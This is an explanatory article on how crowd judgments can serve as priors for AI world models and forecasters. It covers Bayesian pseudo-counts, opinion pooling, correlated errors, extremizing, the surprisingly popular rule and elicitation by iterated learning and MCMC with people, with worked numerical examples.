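# Crowd judgments as priors in AI world models: theory, experiments and use in forecasting

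## How a crowd's judgment can enter a learned model

A crowd judgment is the pooled belief of many people about one question, such as the price of an election contract on a betting market, the average of a hundred guesses at the peak of next winter's flu season, or a tally of which photographs people like. Statisticians and AI researchers add these judgments to models that otherwise learn from data, usually because the data are scarce or arrive late. People may know something that is not yet in the data, but they may also all be wrong in the same direction, and the model then reproduces their error.

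Prior elicitation is one precedent for putting a crowd's judgment into a model. Bayesian statisticians have used it since the 1960s to turn experts' beliefs into probability distributions. An analyst questions a doctor or an engineer and converts the answers. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work in *Prior knowledge elicitation* and concluded that few modellers do it routinely, because they lack general methods, software that fits their other tools, and success stories. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to ask. *elicito* (2025), which describes a software package for prior elicitation, separates questions about a model's parameters from questions about outcomes. Questions about outcomes suit a crowd better, because far more people can guess how many patients a hospital will admit than can estimate a transmission parameter.

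Machine-learning researchers have paid large numbers of people small sums to label images and text. Workers make mistakes, so several label each item. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, traces much of the work on combining their answers to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. The method starts with a majority vote, uses it to estimate how often each worker errs, re-estimates the labels by giving more weight to the more accurate workers, and repeats. Vaughan's survey also covers how people and algorithms together forecast geopolitical and economic events. Much of that work grew out of forecasting tournaments, in which organisers collect probabilities for future events and score them once the outcomes are known.

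### The basic terms

A world model is the part of an AI system, explicit or learned, that represents how the world works and predicts what will happen. In a self-driving car, it predicts whether the cyclist ahead will swerve. The idea dates back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of their surroundings and use them to try out actions before taking them. There is no agreed definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the term for the physical world. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, a compact representation of an environment that lets an agent predict how the environment may change. Under the broader definition, an epidemic model counts, and so does whatever inside a language model produces its forecast of an election.

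Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for combining belief with data. In the notation of Mikkola and colleagues, where θ is the unknown quantity and y the data, it reads:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability a model assigns to each possible θ before using the data. For a coin, the prior might give a high probability to the coin being fair. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the data for each possible θ. A fair coin, for example, gives nine heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time. The posterior, p(θ | y), combines the prior and the likelihood, so after nine heads the probability that the coin is fair might be lower. The remaining term, p(y), only scales the posterior so that its probabilities total one.

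A crowd aggregate is a single forecast or distribution computed from many people's judgments. For example, if three people say 60%, 70% and 80%, averaging their forecasts gives an aggregate of 70%. A weighted average of forecasts is called a linear opinion pool, and *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) describes it as the most common way to combine forecasts of a continuous quantity.

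*Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (Maynard-Reid and Chajewska, 2001) offers a basis for choosing the weights, which critics have often called arbitrary. Each person's weight should be the share of all the evidence that this person has seen. Suppose one doctor has treated 100 patients, of whom 60% recovered, and another has treated 300, of whom 80% recovered. Weights of one quarter and three quarters give 75%, which is the recovery rate among all 400 patients. This works only if the doctors saw different patients. Judges who share evidence add less information than the same number of judges with separate evidence.

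Three more terms describe forecast quality. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

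The Brier score mixes the other two qualities, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out how to take it apart:

mean Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the score a forecaster gets by always forecasting the overall frequency. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, all of it uncertainty. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) similarly describes any model that always predicts the base rate as having good calibration but no discrimination. A second forecaster says 60% on five days, which include all the wet ones, and 0% on the other five. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12, because discrimination lowers the score by 0.09.

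Calibration alone can therefore be badly misleading. Resin re-examined a popular recalibration method on seven image classifiers and found that, on a test with 100 classes, it removed more than nine tenths of their average miscalibration, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A crowd's judgment could have a similar effect on a forecaster, making its overconfident forecasts less extreme but also less able to distinguish between cases.

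### How much is a crowd worth?

Suppose the staff of a company believe, on average, that 70% of its projects finish on time. A modeller who wants to use this belief as a prior must also decide how much weight to give it, usually by choosing a pseudo-count, the number of observations the prior is worth. With a pseudo-count of 20, the staff's belief counts as much as 20 observed projects, 14 of them on time and 6 late. The prior is then Beta(14, 6), a distribution over on-time rates from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.70.

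Ten real projects now finish, three of them on time. To update a Beta distribution, we add the successes to its first number and the failures to its second. The posterior is Beta(17, 13), with a mean of 17/30, or 0.57. The ten projects alone would give 0.30.

If the same staff's belief is worth 4 observations instead, the prior is Beta(2.8, 1.2). After the same ten projects, the posterior is Beta(5.8, 8.2), with a mean of 0.41. The company now expects most of its projects to be late, whereas in the first calculation it expected most to be on time, and only the pseudo-count differs between the two. When the crowd's belief is worth m observations and there are n real ones, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the crowd's estimate and the observed rate, and the crowd's weight is m/(m + n). That weight is two thirds in the first calculation and two sevenths in the second.

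More data narrow the gap. After 100 projects, 30 of them on time, the two versions give 0.37 and 0.32. A badly chosen pseudo-count distorts the estimate most when there are few data, which is also when a prior is most useful.

Neither the 70% figure nor the size of the crowd determines the right pseudo-count, since 500 employees who all heard the same optimistic announcement do not provide 500 independent observations. The pseudo-count has to come from other evidence, such as how accurate the same people's earlier estimates were.

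A single event, such as an election, has no frequency to measure, so the modeller converts the crowd's 70% into odds of 7 to 3. For each piece of news, the modeller multiplies the odds by the probability of that news if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no. News that is twice as probable if the answer is no halves the odds to 7 to 6, or about 54%. The size of each update depends on how strong the modeller judges the news to be.

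### The routes

The crowd's weight is explicit in the Beta example. Many working systems use the crowd's judgments at a different point, where their weight has another name or isn't named at all.

The method closest to the example is a prior over a model's parameters. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) predicts how one person will rate photographs. It describes each person's taste with 391 numbers, far too many to learn from ten ratings, so it uses the average and spread of the numbers fitted to 219 other people as the prior. With no ratings from the new person, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was .640. It rose to .648 with ten ratings and .676 with a hundred. Without the prior, ten ratings gave .325.

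The modellers chose the form of this prior and set its width from the other raters' data. A person's own ratings can override the prior, but they move the estimate almost entirely along directions in which the 219 raters already differed from one another, so the model can barely learn a taste that nobody in the crowd had.

A prior can also cover structure, meaning which variables depend on which. The modeller gives each candidate diagram of these dependencies a probability, and data can make a different diagram the most probable if the prior gave it a probability above zero. Pooling people's diagrams is harder than pooling single numbers. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska describe two people with six observations each. Both find two variables unrelated, but the twelve observations together show a relation, so a vote on the diagram would miss it.

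People sometimes have views on a quantity the model computes but not on the model's parameters. The modeller can then leave the prior alone and multiply the posterior by an extra term for the crowd, as McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) did in *Chimeric Forecasting* with crowd forecasts of an influenza season's peak. The modeller sets the term's weight, for instance by raising the crowd's density to a power. A power of one half halves the term's contribution to the log posterior. Multiplying the density by a constant has no effect, because the constant cancels when the posterior is normalised. As data accumulate, they can outweigh the crowd's term. But a crowd that follows the news has often seen the same data as the model, and those data are then counted twice.

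Crowd beliefs can also be a training target. In *Improving machine learning model calibration using probabilistic labels*, participants stated how strongly they believed that a white blood cell in an image was cancerous. The researchers trained neural networks on those probabilities and, for comparison, on yes-or-no labels. Targets that keep the spread of people's answers are called soft labels.

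In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to correct another model's forecasts, with one penalty for missing the outcome and another for departing from the histogram of human forecasts. The outcome alone cannot teach the model how sure to be. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6 and receive the same penalty for any yes or no outcome, though the first is equivalent to 50 observations and the second to 5. The histogram penalty distinguishes between them, so agreement among forecasters acts as a pseudo-count.

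Relying on agreement among forecasters is reasonable on Metaculus, where people post probabilities, provided they agree for good reasons. It is less reliable on Polymarket, where people trade contracts and there is no distribution of individual forecasts. Dai and colleagues instead use the spread of the market price over time, which measures price movement rather than disagreement among traders. The designers of such a system choose how heavily to weight each penalty, though in this case the results changed little over a broad range of weights. After training, the crowd's influence is stored in the network's parameters, and new outcomes cannot change it until someone retrains the network.

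The same holds when the crowd shapes a model's internal representations. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started from a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. They adjusted a "teacher" model to reproduce those choices, used it to judge many new triplets, and trained other vision models to match its judgments. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, but after this training it placed them near other animals.

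The weight in this case is a setting, λ, that penalises changes to a model's original parameters, so a larger λ means less human influence. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgment is full of flaws and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

With a large language model (LLM), the crowd's estimate can go into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives an LLM the market price as an anchor and lets it search the web and revise its estimate step by step. No rule sets how much weight the LLM gives the price or how much new evidence it takes to override it. The weight depends on what the LLM learned in training about such numbers, and it may change from question to question.

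Murphy also tried a standard Bayesian update, in which the LLM only judges how well each search result fits a yes and a no, and Bayes' rule is then used to calculate the new probability. On the 80 questions tested, the best version of this method was less accurate than the free-form update, scoring 65.7 against 70.4 on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

Finally, a forecaster can leave the model unchanged and average its output with the crowd's, using past results to set the weights. *AIA Forecaster (2025)*, a technical report on an LLM forecasting system, fits the weights by regression on questions that have already resolved. The market price got a weight of 0.14 on one set of questions and 0.67 on another, where the market was harder to beat. The 0.14 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58, but the contrast suggests that the crowd's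 weight depends on the questions and on the model it is combined with. News about one question changes the average only through the model's forecast or the market price, because the weights stay fixed until someone refits them.

### Facts and values

Later data can correct a crowd's belief about a fact. If the staff are wrong about when their projects will finish, late projects will reveal it. But the prior in *Undertone* is about taste, and a person who dislikes photographs that most people love has not made a mistake. Only that person's own ratings can correct the model, and they matter most where tastes diverge. On a collection of artworks, the prior alone reached a correlation of .421, and adding a hundred of a person's ratings raised it to .627. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that their prior pulls predictions towards majority taste and works least well for people unlike any of the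 raters.

Some crowd judgments, such as whether a lizard is more like a fish than like a leaf, depend partly on biology and partly on how people like to sort things. Moral judgments are even harder to check against facts. They have no outcome from which to compute a Brier score, and people must decide whose later judgments count as data before they can say what would overrule the crowd.

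## When theory says a crowd prior should help

The pseudo-count in the staff example had to be based on something other than the size of the crowd. Much of what it depends on can be derived from theory, starting with how large the members' errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. If the crowd's judgment is being combined with a model, the pseudo-count also depends on how much information the model already has.

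### What averaging gains

Suppose three people give an event 60%, 70% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. The crowd's forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.090. The difference, 0.007, is the average squared distance of the three forecasts from their own mean, and the same relation holds for any forecasts and any outcome:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of opinion

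This holds because each person's error is the crowd's error plus that person's difference from the crowd. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the differences above and below the mean cancel. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof line by line for weighted averages, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the result to many other measures of error.

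Spread is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of its members. This guarantee is weak because the best member may still beat the crowd. More spread also doesn't always make the crowd more accurate. If a fourth person says 5%, the spread rises from 0.007 to 0.084, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 0.090 to 0.214.

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if its weighted average has a lower expected squared error than a randomly drawn member. The paper re-analyses a sports-betting experiment in which the information given to participants had made their bets more biased. The crowd wasn't particularly accurate, but it still beat its members in every condition. The standard for a crowd prior is higher, because it has to improve on what the model would have predicted without it.

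### How many judges a crowd is worth

Let n judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and let the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². This simplifies to:

variance of the mean = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding judges shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Independent judges would give σ²/n, so the correlated crowd is worth this many independent judges:

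effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, 100 judges are worth about 4.8, and no number of judges is ever worth more than 5.

| Judges | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The same limit applies to panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

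This gives the modeller a way to choose a pseudo-count. If the errors of 500 employees correlate at 0.2, the employees provide about as much information as five independent judges. If one employee's belief provides as much information as four finished projects, the crowd's pseudo-count should be roughly 20, not the 2,000 it would be if the employees' errors were independent.

The correlation comes from whatever the judges have in common. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) treats judgments as independent only after conditioning on all their common causes, such as shared evidence or discussion. Averaging the staff's forecasts cancels their individual misreadings of the optimistic announcement, but the average still reflects the announcement's optimism.

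A bias common to everyone does not shrink at all. With a common bias of b, the crowd's expected squared error is:

b² + σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

If judges share a bias of 10 percentage points and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20 points, one judge has an expected squared error of 0.05, a fifth of it from the bias. Averaging 100 judges reduces the expected squared error to 0.0104, nearly all of it from the bias, and averaging a million would only reduce it to about 0.01. The bias can't be detected from how closely the judges agree, because it shifts all their estimates equally.

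Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, describes a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel's scores look much more reliable than they are.

Once enough questions have resolved, a modeller can easily correct a constant bias by measuring it and subtracting it. This doesn't work when everyone errs in the same direction on each question but that direction changes from question to question.

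### Averaging a crowd with a model

Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a crowd's have one of 0.15, with no bias in either. It may seem obvious that the better forecaster should get most of the weight, but the right weight also depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. Writing σ_m for the model's error and σ_c for the crowd's, the crowd weight that minimises the variance of the blend is:

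w = (σ_m² − ρσ_mσ_c) / (σ_m² + σ_c² − 2ρσ_mσ_c)

This is the two-forecast case of a method that the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces to Bates and Granger in 1969. The numerator is zero when ρ equals σ_m/σ_c, which here is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that, in general, a blend can beat both forecasts only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger.

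| Correlation of errors | Best crowd weight | Error of best blend | Error of a 50:50 blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.093 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.098 | 0.109 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 0.100 | 0.115 |

The crowd's forecast is useful when its errors are unrelated to the model's, but it adds almost nothing well before the correlation between their errors reaches 0.67. A plain average of the two forecasts is worse than the model alone once the correlation passes 0.25. Above 0.67, the formula gives the crowd a negative weight, so the best forecast is further from the crowd's than the model's own forecast is. Few modellers would trust an estimated correlation enough to use a negative weight.

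The correlation between the model's errors and the crowd's is hard to estimate from a small sample. With 50 resolved questions, a true correlation of 0.5 will usually produce an estimate between 0.26 and 0.68, and the crowd would be useful at the low end of that range and worthless at the high end. *Forecast combinations* reports extensive comparisons in which methods that ignored correlations did better than methods that tried to estimate them. But in the example with ρ = 0.5, ignoring the correlation would give the crowd 31% of the weight and produce an error of 0.101, slightly worse than leaving the crowd out.

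The formula also implies that a weaker forecaster can be the better addition. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five AI models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that the rest of the team could make up for losing either one. The sample is small and the gaps have no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of the gaps.

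A modeller often doesn't know how good the added source is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in that position can be sure of gaining from an AI's forecast. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not correlate positively with the person's, a safe rule for using it always exists. If the errors do correlate positively, a safe rule requires their highest plausible covariance to be smaller than the AI's lowest plausible covariance with the truth, multiplied by the share of the person's forecast variance that is error. The same algebra applies to a model that uses crowd judgments.

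Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 models. It was 0.22 for predicted results of social science survey experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Blending human and model forecasts could still help despite the 0.96 correlation, because chance in the outcome adds the same error to both forecasts and so raises the correlation. If two forecasters each give 70% to something that doesn't happen, both are wrong by 0.7, however independently they reasoned.

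Suppose chance adds a variance of 0.15 to each forecast's error in the example above, where judgment errors correlate at 0.5. The total errors then correlate at 0.95, but the cut-off also rises, from 0.67 to 0.96, and the best crowd weight is still 14%. The ForecastBench result is also weak evidence about good crowds, because its human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what a constant 50% forecast would score.

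The survey experiments are more informative. When Byun and Wilder prompted the model to reason as a contrarian, its squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation between its errors and human errors fell to −0.34. The error of the human–AI combination fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A language model's errors may correlate with the public's because it learned from what the public wrote. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) represent this with a pool of cues, each an independent noisy measurement of the truth. A person and an AI have each seen some of the cues, and the overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person has already seen. The paper covers people who receive advice from an AI, but the same arithmetic works when a model receives advice from a crowd.

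Suppose a model has 10 equally good cues and a crowd has 5, and let the error variance of a single cue be 1. The model alone has an error variance of 0.100. A modeller who assumes that the two share no cues weights their estimates 10 to 5 and expects a variance of 1/15, or 0.067, whatever the actual overlap. That is correct if all the crowd's cues are new to the model. If the model already has three of them, those three count twice and the true variance is 0.093. With four shared cues it is 0.102, and with all five it is 0.111, both worse than the model alone.

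Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. Someone who knew which cues overlapped would count each one once, and using the crowd's judgment could then not make their estimate worse. But nobody can list the cues behind an election forecast, so forecasters have to guess the overlap or infer it from past errors.

In this model, an AI that gathers more cues from the same pool keeps roughly the same overlap coefficient, because it collects cues the crowd has and cues the crowd lacks in fixed proportions. But the AI sees a growing share of the crowd's cues. A crowd prior should therefore be worth less to an AI that has read more of what the crowd has read and written, and worth most when the crowd knows something that is missing from the training text, such as this week's news.

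### Linear and logarithmic pooling

A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, whereas a linear pool averages the probabilities. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, the linear pool gives 74.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 91%. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, and a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, which no later evidence can reverse.

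The pools also differ in whether the order of pooling and updating matters. Suppose two people say 20% and 80%, and then see news that is four times as probable if the answer is yes. Pooling their forecasts first and then updating gives 80% with either method. If each person updates first, their forecasts become 50% and 94%. The logarithmic pool of these is still 80%, but the linear pool is 72%. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska list this dependence on order among the standard objections to linear pooling.

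When there are several possible outcomes, linear pooling has the advantage that merging some of them doesn't change the probability it gives the others. Suppose one person gives three election candidates 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. The linear pool gives the first candidate 50%, as both people do. The logarithmic pool gives the first candidate 56%, or 50% if the two rivals are first merged into "someone else". The difference matters for a world model because a modeller may later want to split or merge its variables.

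Both pools stay too close to the base rate when each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two people with separate evidence each arrive at 30%. Either pool gives 30%. But each person's evidence raised the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7, a factor of 3.9, and applying that factor twice gives 62%. The correct answer would be 30% if both people had seen the same evidence, and between 30% and 62% if their evidence partly overlapped.

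Forecasters call this correction extremizing. It moves the average forecast away from the prior, so its direction depends on what the prior is. If the prior is 10% and the average forecast is 30%, the forecast should go up. Extremizing away from 50% would instead lower it, to 16% if the odds are squared. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that when the prior is known, moving the average away from it by a suitable amount is substantially better than plain averaging.

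An example adapted from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows how much accuracy averaging can lose. Ten shop managers each know only their own shop's sales, and all of them know that a shop sells 100 units on average. Today every shop sold 120. Each manager estimates the total at 1,020, which is 120 plus 900 for the other nine shops. The average estimate is therefore 1,020, but the true total is 1,200. Someone who knows that the expected total was 1,000 can multiply the 20-unit difference by ten and add it to 1,000 to get the right answer.

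Someone who doesn't know the expected total cannot make that correction. The same work proves that in this setting no rule can guarantee a larger improvement than plain averaging. For ten people, averaging guarantees 19% of the improvement available to someone who has seen every signal.

An average can also be too close to the prior because everyone started from the same one. Suppose ten doctors each start out believing that 50% of patients recover, and give that belief as much weight as evidence from five patients. Each then sees five patients, four of whom recover. Every doctor now estimates 65%, so the average is also 65%. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska's formula counts the shared starting belief once instead of ten times, which gives 77%.

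### When the majority is wrong

When the majority is wrong, extremizing increases the error. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can select the minority's answer. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One test question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. To see how the rule works, suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. Also assume that everyone knows these percentages, starts out thinking the two answers equally likely, and then treats their own impression as evidence.

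By Bayes' rule, people who lean towards yes give yes a probability of 60%, so they expect 78% of the crowd to say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). People who lean towards no give yes a probability of 20% and expect 66% of the crowd to say yes. The true answer is no, so 60% vote yes, and the average prediction is 73%. Yes gets fewer votes than predicted, so no is the surprisingly popular answer. If the true answer were yes, 90% would vote yes against an average prediction of 77%, and the rule would choose yes.

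Asking people how confident they are cannot replace the second question. Prelec and colleagues construct two cases with different right answers. In both, two thirds of people vote yes with a confidence of 2/3 and the rest vote no with a confidence of 5/6, but the right answer is no in the first case and yes in the second.

Across 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Art prices show why a majority can be less accurate than its average member. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, and each uses that knowledge when pricing an unfamiliar picture. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

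The proof assumes a very large crowd whose members share a prior, know how common each impression would be under each answer, and form their impressions independently once the answer is fixed. It also assumes that each impression is more common when the answer it supports is true. Real crowds break these assumptions. On general knowledge questions, where most predicted splits were close to even, the rule reduced errors by only 14%, compared with 48% on state capitals. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if people have no idea what others think and predict a 50:50 split, the rule returns the majority answer.

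The rule fails more badly when a misinformed minority knows that it is a minority. Suppose 10% of people believe a hoax and correctly expect 10% agreement, while everyone else expects only 3% to believe it. The average prediction is 3.7%, less than the actual 10%, so the hoax is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. People can also manipulate the rule by predicting too little support for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying for accurate predictions to discourage this.

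There is little evidence on future events. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* reported that the rule beat several alternatives among self-rated experts on American football. Lee, Danileiko and Vi later disclosed in a corrigendum that a coding error had affected the rule's accuracy figures for that group, so the original result deserves little weight.

Another drawback of using the rule as a prior is that it gives an answer without a probability. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) fits a statistical version of the same model that gives a probability for each answer and allows for noisy predictions.

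*Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) adapts the rule to groups of classifiers, programs that assign items to categories. Classifiers don't predict each other's votes, so Luo and Liu trained a second model for each one to predict what share of the other classifiers would agree with it on a given item. The method averages these predictions and picks the label that gets more votes than predicted. Another version trains a single model to recognise items on which the majority is likely to be wrong. Both versions improved on majority voting in tests on twelve datasets.

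Luo and Liu's method resembles the human rule less closely than it seems to. A person who knows about Harrisburg uses private knowledge to predict other people's votes. Luo and Liu's second models learn from the same training data as the classifiers, so they can learn a pattern of majority mistakes only if those data already contain it.

### When data overrule the prior

A prior matters less and less as data accumulate, provided it gave the truth a probability above zero and the data are more probable under the truth than under the alternatives. The more strongly the data favour the truth, the faster this happens. Suppose a crowd gives the truth odds of 1 to 9. Four observations are enough to make the truth more likely than not if each is twice as probable under the truth as under the alternatives, but it takes 24 if each is only 1.1 times as probable.

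If every observation is equally probable under both answers, more observations never change the odds. In Prelec and colleagues' two cases, for example, a modeller who knows only the votes and confidences, and thinks the two cases equally likely, will still think so however many more votes come in.

Epidemic models can have the same problem. Suppose a city reports 1,000 flu cases a week. This could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors report 10%, or 20,000 of which they report 5%. More weeks of reports improve the estimate of the product of infections and reporting rate, but not of either number separately. If the modeller takes the reporting rate from a crowd of doctors, the doctors' belief will determine the estimate of infections however many reports come in. The pseudo-count formula m/(m + n) will badly understate the influence of that belief, because none of the n reports helps to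 separate infections from the reporting rate.

Priors over causal structure have the same problem. If two variables rise and fall together, a model in which the first causes the second can fit the records exactly as well as one in which the second causes the first. In that case, only a different kind of data, such as an experiment that changes one of the variables, can correct the crowd's view of which causes which, no matter how many such records there are.

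## How researchers draw structured priors out of many people

A crowd's beliefs about which variables depend on which are hard to correct with data and hard to collect. Most people can give a probability of rain, but a network of relations has too many possible forms for them to give a probability for each. Eight people form 28 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible friendship networks. Researchers therefore ask many small questions and reconstruct the distribution from the answers.

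### Passing guesses along a chain

In iterated learning, each person learns from data generated from the previous person's answer. To study beliefs about how long men live, for example, the experimenter picks a random age up to 150 and asks the first participant how long a man who has reached that age will live in total. If the answer is 80, the experimenter picks a random age between 1 and 80, say 33, and asks the next participant the same question. An age of 33 is weak evidence about a lifespan, so this participant relies mostly on prior belief. After enough rounds, the answers no longer depend on the starting age.

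*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) lists nine human priors that researchers have measured this way, including those for the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes, and gives GPT-4 the same tasks. It estimates that a chain takes from one round, for the bias of a coin, to eleven, for film takings, to settle.

The chain settles on the prior because each step leaves that distribution unchanged. Suppose the last answer, h, is a random draw from the shared prior p(h), and the experimenter generates evidence e from it with probability p(e | h). The next participant applies Bayes' rule and answers with a random draw from the posterior, p(h | e). Averaged over all the possible evidence, the posterior equals the prior, so the new answer is also a draw from p(h). A chain that starts from a different distribution moves towards the prior,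 provided it can get from any answer to any other. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) notes that the process mirrors Gibbs sampling, a standard way for a computer to draw from a complicated distribution.

The proof assumes that participants share one prior and answer with a random draw from their posterior instead of their single best guess. It also assumes that they interpret the evidence according to how the experimenter generated it, and *PriorProbe* (2026) warns that a mismatch can bias the result. In the lifespan task, someone who assumes the man is probably middle-aged, because most men they meet are, will interpret "33" differently from someone who knows the experimenter drew the age at random. If participants' priors differ, the chain settles on a blend that may not match any participant's prior or even the average of their priors.

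### Choosing between two options

In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths asked even less of participants, who saw two objects and chose the one that belonged to a given category. One object was the current state of the chain and the other was a random variation on it. The chosen object became the current state, and the computer proposed a new variation.

The method assumes that people choose in proportion to subjective probability. If the current state is x and the proposal is x\*, the chance of choosing the proposal is:

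p(x\*) / (p(x\*) + p(x))

Psychologists have long used this formula, the Luce choice rule, to describe how people choose. Statisticians call it the Barker rule, one of several rules that make a chain visit each state in proportion to its probability.

Suppose someone believes that, among three classmates, all three pairs are friends with a probability of 60%, two pairs with 30% and one pair with 10%. The computer starts at "one pair" and always proposes one of the other two patterns at random. Half the time it proposes "three pairs", which the person picks with probability 60/70, so the chance of moving there is 43%. The chance of moving to "two pairs" is half of 30/40, or 37.5%. Repeating the calculation gives the probability of each state after further choices:

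| Choices made | Three pairs | Two pairs | One pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 42.9% | 37.5% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 30.9% | 10.2% |

The probabilities approach 60%, 30% and 10%, though the person never stated a number. Once the chain reaches these probabilities, it keeps them, because moves in opposite directions cancel. The probability of moving from three pairs to two is 0.6 × ½ × 30/90, or 0.10, and the probability of moving back is 0.3 × ½ × 60/90, also 0.10. The same holds for any two states, since p(x)p(x\*)/(p(x) + p(x\*)) does not change when x and x\* are swapped. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, call this condition detailed balance. They also note that the choice rule fits choices between two options well but does not seem to extend to more, which is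 a good reason to offer only two.

People often favour the likelier option more strongly than the rule assumes. Sanborn and Griffiths show that the chain then samples from the prior raised to a power. With a power of two, the classmates example would give 78%, 20% and 2%. These probabilities are in the right order but too extreme, so a modeller who used them as a prior would be overconfident. If people always picked the likelier option, the chain would stop at "three pairs" and the modeller would learn nothing about the other two options.

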